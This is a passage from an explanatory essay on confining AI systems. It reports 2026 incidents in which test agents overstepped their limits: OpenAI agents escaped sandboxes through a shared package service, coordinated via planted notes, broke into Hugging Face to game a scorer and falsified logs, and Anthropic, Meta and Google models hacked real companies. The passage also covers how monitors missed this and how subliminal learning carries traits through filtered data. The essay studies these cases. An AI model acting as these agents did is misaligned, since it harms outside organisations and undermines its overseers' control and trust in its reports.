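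- A later AI must be able to benefit from the change, which may mean discovering it from inside the new box.

AI can already reach manufacturers because companies ask it for help with design. An AI that drafts specifications could also reach suppliers' staff.

It is much less certain that a model's aim would last until the chip was in use. Krishna and colleagues say that a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to reach the market. Jalapeño's schedule was faster, but even so, OpenAI says that earlier generations of its models helped to design the chip, while its latest models are helping to program it. The models that worked on the design may therefore never run on it in regular service. Their aims would have to include helping a successor, and the help would be useful only if the successor had the same aims. A model that starts each task without memory of the last would also need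 an aim that came from its training rather than from a single conversation.

The AI must also know how its contribution fits into the whole. An agent that shrinks one arithmetic circuit may have no information about the sandbox that will run on the finished chip years later. Agents that coordinate the entire design process would know more. Siemens sells one that covers everything from writing the circuit description to the final physical checks (Siemens, 2026).

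Open advice might get past the checks more easily than a hidden change. Suppose engineers ask an AI whether a security feature is worth the space it takes on the chip. If the AI advises against it and they agree, the specification will omit the feature and the finished chip will pass every test. The engineers can question the AI's reasons, but they are already under pressure to save space and power.

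There is no public case of a confined AI influencing a hardware manufacturer toward the AI's own aims. The systems at Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have changed real chips, but engineers asked them to, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the AI was pursuing anything else. The concern that hardware may arrive compromised is better supported, because people have intercepted and altered equipment before. An AI's influence over its own future hardware remains theoretical. A path to the manufacturer exists, but there is no evidence for the rest of the argument.

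### Defences and their costs

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from a flaw in any one design. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, lists Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras alongside the company's own chip in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But TSMC makes advanced chips for all three suppliers, so a buyer that uses several of them may still depend on one foundry. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* notes that adopting new hardware also requires changes to security-critical code, and each change is another chance to make a mistake.

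Governments can have sensitive chips made in factories they have vetted, but these often lack the newest processes, and a new leading-edge factory costs well over $10 billion. Open-source processors let outsiders study the design, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they are far slower than current AI hardware. The paper also says that a data centre that rival states could both trust might take years of joint work.

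Designers can make a layout harder to tamper with before they send it to the foundry. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers hardened 7-nanometre layouts, and three experts looked for ways to insert trojans in them. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. Designers can also add circuits that detect tampering, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that a malicious manufacturer could alter those circuits too.

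Provenance records show where each part came from and who has handled it. They can combine serial numbers, tamper-evident seals and cryptographic keys inside the chips. According to CNAS, Google can remotely verify that chips in its data centres have not been compromised, but commercial features of this kind are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. People can also fake a part's history. In one reported case described by CNAS, a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Even a perfect record would not reveal a fault in the original design.

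A cheaper approach is to keep the parts that enforce the box separate from the parts that run the AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests separate verification hardware for treaties, so that each machine can specialise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to AI chips to check or restrict how the chips are used. This processor would have a fully open design and sit in a tamper-proof enclosure.

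The same approach would suit an AI box. A network filter or log recorder doesn't need the latest chip, so operators could build these parts from older, simpler ones. Puschner and colleagues found every planted change in the three older generations they examined. The AI could then run on processors that nobody can fully inspect, as long as its approved output had to pass through inspected hardware. This wouldn't stop physical emissions, and someone would still have to write the filter's rules.

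Operators could also keep the AI from helping to design the hardware that confines it. This would take some extra engineering time for a simple filter, but for a whole AI processor it would mean giving up the help that made Jalapeño's nine-month schedule possible.

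## Software suppliers, shared services and the sandbox failures of 2026

Most of what turns an ordinary computer into a box is software, including the rules in its network filter, and operators write very little of it themselves. During 2026, AI models from four companies got onto the internet from tests that should have kept them off it, each time through software or a test environment that another firm had supplied.

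### The software under a sandbox

Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) lists games from unknown developers and downloads from dubious websites as typical programs to run in one. On most servers, the Linux kernel enforces the sandbox's restrictions, and it has grown to about 40 million lines of code. Most of that code supports devices that any particular machine lacks, but the rest is still far more than an operator could read.

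A program in a sandbox also needs libraries, ready-made code for common jobs such as opening a compressed file. Programmers download them as packages from a package repository, a public store that almost anyone can contribute to. Packages usually depend on other packages. Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that installing an average package from npm, the main repository for JavaScript code, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

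In the coding test, the AI may need to install the libraries a program uses before it can repair the program. The operators can provide them in three ways. They can copy a fixed set into the sandbox beforehand, but then someone has to predict what every task will need. They can let the sandbox connect to the public repository, which gives up the isolation. Or they can run their own package service, which fetches packages from the public repositories and passes them to the sandboxes.

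The package service is a compromise that keeps researchers productive, but it connects to both the sandboxes and the internet, so isolation depends on the service passing on packages and nothing else. If many sandboxes use the same service, it also connects them to each other.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explained why an operator who read every line of source code still could not be sure a program was safe. People write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that computers run. Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system (and not the Thompson of the evolved circuit), described a compiler that added a secret way in to the Unix login program whenever it translated that program, and passed this behaviour on to every new compiler built with it. The source code of both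 the login program and the compiler could be harmless, and the finished programs would still be compromised.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody who runs a modern computer can follow that advice, but there are partial remedies. In 2009 David A. Wheeler showed how to test a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with the help of a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. A match rules out Thompson's trick unless someone has compromised both compilers in the same way. The trusted base of a sandbox therefore includes both the kernel and the tools that built it.

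Attackers used a similar gap against the American software company SolarWinds. They added a backdoor to its network management product while the company's machines were building it, so the programmers' source code looked normal and the finished updates carried a genuine signature. Customers who followed the usual security advice to install updates promptly were therefore exposed. About 18,000 customers received the altered updates in 2020, and the attackers then broke into roughly a hundred companies and nine US government agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December, about nine months after the first altered updates went out, while investigating a theft of its own tools.

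XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, depended largely on one volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second too long, not through a routine review of source code. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones.

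### How OpenAI's agents began leaving notes

People carried out both of those attacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke through a package service from inside their sandboxes. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The containers got their software packages from a shared service, a commercial product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

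The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach, and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Lampson's list includes this crude kind of leak, in which a program leaves a file for somebody else to collect, but here the agents reading the notes were confined too.

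By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call responders said there was no need to stop the test.

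On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed and crashed the service. OpenAI then discovered the compromise, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were on the internet again through the same service, and OpenAI traces their main route out to a separate flaw that nobody had known about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant.

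OpenAI later found that training had encouraged this behaviour. Some training tasks were impossible as set, usually by accident, and an agent that got around the obstacle by using the system in an unintended way still earned its reward. Such probing became more common over one training run. Bird and Layzell's radio is a closer comparison for these agents than for a model that only writes text, because the agents could earn rewards by interfering with the software around them.

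### The attack on Hugging Face

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that an agent with an impossible task started a new message board on the evening of 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was available to the public.

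Most of the agents on the board had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

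The agents worked together to achieve things that probably none of them could have managed alone. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so the rest could learn from the results. Several agents set up alarms to report on the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their work and stopped running.

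The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day another discovery gave the agents a way into the company's servers, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join the effort. About 700 agents took part in all, including over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board during this period.

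The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters. OpenAI says they went from controlling a single server process to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents apparently wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents broke in to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

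The attack began to wind down early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators think that some outside process ended their runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July led staff to the stolen logins, and the two companies made the connection the next day.

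Some agents also tampered with the software used in the tests. On 9 July one of them replaced a trusted item in the package service with its own version. Any test machine that later fetched the item would have run the agent's program, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. This resembled the SolarWinds attack, except that the attacker was inside the box and the customer was the box's operator. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator control. Because agents could leave tools in the rebuilt service for later agents to use, resetting the individual containers didn't give each agent a fresh start.

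### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, took no payment, and used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't question the research model that led the attack, and OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty extracts of reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

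The investigators' agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and how effective the safeguards were. The most detailed account of how well OpenAI had built and guarded the box is therefore the company's own. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

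Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to search them with AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

The transcripts weren't wholly reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified some entries, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. Every case the investigators found was a small test, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but together they leave some doubt about how well OpenAI had protected its logs from the agents.

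### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, described all four cases.

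The same outside firm had built all the exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with the firm.

- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
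- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.
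- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

The Mythos 5 case shows how quickly a model in a faulty sandbox can start supplying software to strangers. Claude didn't know the security company existed. The company was affected because it automatically installs software that other people publish.

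Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. In July Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend.

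By September, Anthropic had revised its view. Its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, and it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the surroundings real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it finish the task, which the company calls "biased reasoning", and had shown "recklessness" about possible harm. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

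Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because a model that identifies such a test as a simulation is correct.

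### Meta, Google and a shared testing firm

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had also broken into another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, in a statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents.

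In September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. As in the earlier incidents, Irregular ran the test and the fictional target shared a real company's name. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular said that the same security issues had caused the other laboratories' incidents and that it had since fixed them. A source quoted by Sabin said that the laboratories and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for these tests.

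Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's and Meta's models, which were connected to the internet by accident, from OpenAI's agents, which used an unknown flaw to connect themselves. This distinction matters most for containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a third kind of case, a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

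| Incident | How the AI reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Escaped through flaws in a shared package service | Broke into Hugging Face and used other outside accounts |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Accidental connection | Broke into outside systems; in one case published a malicious package |
| Meta, one incident | Accidental connection | Broke into another company |
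| Google, three incidents | Accidental connection | Broke into three companies, then stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute, one incident | Access given on purpose | Took unauthorised actions |

### Misconfiguration or capable agents?

Many security specialists would call these failures familiar. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that basic precautions known for three decades still decide the outcome. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) is harsher. It calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal containment requirements.

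This reading is clearly right about how the models got out through the accidental connections. Any program on those machines could reach the internet, so the models didn't have to find a hidden opening. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and says that checking every path to the internet beforehand could have revealed the problem.

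Even an ordinary mistake like this is a problem for boxing. Anthropic's first incident dates from January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July. The mistake occurred at a firm that specialises in testing AI models, and it affected three leading AI companies because they all used that firm. If a box is secure only when everyone configures it correctly, it will sometimes be insecure, and a mistake at a shared supplier may expose several operators at once.

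The OpenAI case is harder to explain as carelessness alone. OpenAI was careless in giving all the agents one login, and its staff let the test continue after the alert in June. The company says that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff did repair the service in early July, and the repair held for less than two days. Between late June and mid-July, agents found and used several flaws in the same product that were unknown to its developer. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them when it first tried to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package service.

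The number of agents helps explain why. Turchin's calculation for repeated use of one AI also applies to many agents running at once. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable opening, the chance that at least one of 20,000 succeeds is about 86 per cent. If they share a message board, the others only have to read how it was done. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but OpenAI did run tens of thousands of agents at once.

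In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) focuses on the notes, in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions that changed what other agents did. Green compares this to a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to the next, and warns that email or shared documents could also carry such instructions between people's personal agents. Each sandbox could stop its own agent from touching forbidden files and still let through a message that redirects the agent.

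The evidence doesn't show that capable agents find *every* opening. The OpenAI agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets, no hacking safeguards and training that had rewarded them for getting around obstacles. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. A hundredfold reduction in the invented figure above would cut the chance of an escape among 20,000 agents from 86 per cent to about 2 per cent. The incidents also reveal only the openings that agents found, and nobody knows how many they missed.

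Still, researchers keep finding weaknesses. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't hold a model skilled at hacking, and *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in a widely used commercial sandbox.

Misconfiguration explains the accidental connections and made the OpenAI escape much easier, but fixing the first flaws wasn't enough because the agents could find new ones. Better network security also wouldn't have changed how the models behaved once they were out. Anthropic now accepts blame for both its security and its models' behavior. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting a "failure of operational security" and as saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

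If misconfiguration caused the failures, operators need to check each test environment before use and respond properly to alerts. If capable agents can keep finding new flaws, operators also have to assume that every service an agent can reach has an undiscovered flaw, and design the sandbox so that one such flaw isn't enough for the agent to escape. OpenAI's changes follow the second approach. It removed the package service from its research containers and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.

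## Code, designs and training data that people put to use

OpenAI's two layers of network controls don't stop people from approving an AI's work and taking it out of the box to install it, build it or train another model on it. As in the coding test, such work can affect the outside world without any part of the box failing. How much an AI could do this way depends largely on how closely people examine the work first, and there is now good evidence about this for code.

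### One change from request to release

Suppose a company sells software that crashes when it imports very large spreadsheets. An engineer describes the bug to an AI agent and asks for a fix. The agent reads the surrounding code, edits about 60 lines and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is added to the company's main code.

The company's automatic tests run first. They catch an unwanted property only if it makes a test fail, and engineers write tests for the situations they think of. The agent may have added tests too, but those reflect its own interpretation of what the repair should do.

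A second AI model may then comment on the change before a human reviewer sees the new lines next to the old ones. The reviewer will probably notice anything out of place, such as a connection to an unfamiliar internet address or an edit to the login code in what is supposed to be a spreadsheet repair, and may also spot ordinary mistakes.

She is much less likely to notice something missing. If the importer should reject certain files and the repair leaves out that check, no line on her screen is wrong, so she has to know the program well enough to expect the check. Problems that depend on code elsewhere in the program are also hard to see, because her screen shows only the lines that changed.

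Code can have unwanted properties without being faulty. If three different libraries would each fix a crash, the agent can choose among them. The company then depends on whoever maintains the chosen library, but no test or reviewer would question the choice, because the library works.

After approval, an engineer merges the change, and the company releases it, often to a few customers first. Monitoring at this stage detects crashes and slowdowns, but not a program that works well while also doing something nobody is measuring. The backdoor in XZ Utils was discovered only because it slowed logins. Once the change is in use, other programmers and agents write code that relies on it, which makes it harder to remove.

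### How much code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covered Anthropic's stock-market filing, put the share at 90 per cent. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in April 2026. Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

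The share of new code generated by AI is probably lower outside Google, though nobody has measured it across the industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. The number of lines still matters a great deal for review, because someone has to read them.

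Some of this work is on the systems that produce later models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used AI tools and how heavily.

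By the tenth month after the announcement, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though developers chose when to start using it. They can't say how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

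Total pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automatic review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. Before the push, 11 out of every 100 pull requests had no human review. The company later had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

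He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reversals of earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures are even less informative about containment, because engineers reverse a change when they notice it causing trouble, and an AI with its own aim would have strong reason to avoid causing trouble they would notice.

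Among changes by the same developer in the same month at the company, the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers weren't approving AI's work more readily than people's. They had too much code to read closely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that after 718 firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision.

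*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Changes with traceable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI.

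Automatic review helps protect against accidents. Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer checking every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may have the same blind spots, and it might also share any aim the model had of its own. A reviewer from another developer would help, although models trained on similar text may still miss similar problems.

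Human reviewers aren't fully independent of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can save careful reviewers time, but they may then check the AI's explanation instead of the code.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company that boxes its AI should have people review the software that enforces the box even after they stop reviewing all its other code.

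### Training data as a path to later models

Companies also use AI output to train other models. In a method called distillation, they may train a newer or smaller model to imitate examples written by a strong one. Chatbot text also ends up on web pages that developers later collect for training. A boxed AI's work can therefore affect a later model even if nobody runs it as a program or follows it as advice.

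Developers can filter training data and remove anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this may not be enough, and called the effect they found subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
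2. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and the separators between them.
3. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In the best-known case, owls rose from about 12 to about 60 per cent of the student's answers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data in the original experiments, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of number lists.

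The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or from very closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If two models start with the same weights, a training step that makes the student's output slightly more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. This tendency is absent when the student starts with different weights.

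Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. Cancelling this shift while the teacher wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect. Shifts taken from one family of models were a poor guide to numbers written by another, which fits the condition about starting models.

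Later experiments have given mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the student model, but not when they trained all the student's weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one setup, the student mentioned wolves in about 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50 per cent of answers when the question came with the standard instruction used in the training data, and in 13 per cent without that instruction.

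Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when training could change all the weights. Constraining the training more tightly or adding more data made the effect stronger, though one might expect tighter constraints to keep out irrelevant influences.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model. They also got it between models with different starting weights, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, only 19 per cent did, by a median of less than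 one point.

A trait can also persist through more than one round of training. Vo and colleagues built chains in which each model was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The researchers had picked two of the three chains partly because more of the teacher's data got through the filter, so other chains might pass on the trait less strongly. When they removed the model's standard opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the teacher. A developer who checked only the model's answers without that instruction would have concluded that the trait was gone.

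A preference for owls is much simpler than a plan. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained on numbers also came to represent unrelated images more like the teacher's chosen subject. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved, hated or merely thought about that subject. At least on that measure, the student seems to pick up a subject more than an attitude towards it, so this would be a poor way to pass on a detailed aim.

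For containment, the experiments mainly show that inspecting the meaning of training data can't guarantee that the data transmits nothing else. The risk is greatest when developers train a new version of a model on output from an older version with the same base. Using a teacher model from a different family should remove most of the effect seen with number lists. However, ordinary prose can carry more hints, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model.

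### Whether any model has done this on purpose

Most of this evidence is about capacity or accidents. The code studies measure how much work reviewers can handle, and in the subliminal learning experiments the researchers planted the traits themselves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code. But there is no public case of a deployed model pursuing an aim of its own through work that people accepted. The malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI reached strangers' computers, but no person had approved it, and Claude was trying to complete an exercise.

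The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to recognise. Someone would have to notice a harmful effect, trace it to a particular piece of work and show that it wasn't an ordinary mistake. Companies that merge thousands of AI-written changes a month already find many bugs in them, and have little reason to ask whether each one was deliberate.

### Which outputs people can check

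The danger of using a confined AI's work depends heavily on the kind of work. One useful way to compare different kinds is by how much people can verify before they rely on the work.

| Output | What a check can establish before use | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | That the formal statement means what they think it means |
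| Program with tests | It gives the right results in the tested cases | Its behaviour in all other cases |
| Molecule or machine design | How a sample or prototype performs in trials | Rare, slow or unmeasured effects |
| Strategic advice | Whether the facts it cites are true | The forecast and the choice of options |

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. A mathematician can state a theorem, have an AI write the proof, and run the proof through Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts only steps allowed by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows, whatever the AI's aims were.

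In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days, working on a scale that human reviewers could not have matched. They also exposed errors in the published human arguments, most of them minor.

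The same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45 per cent came with proof code that a computer could check. That left nearly 400 for people to check themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

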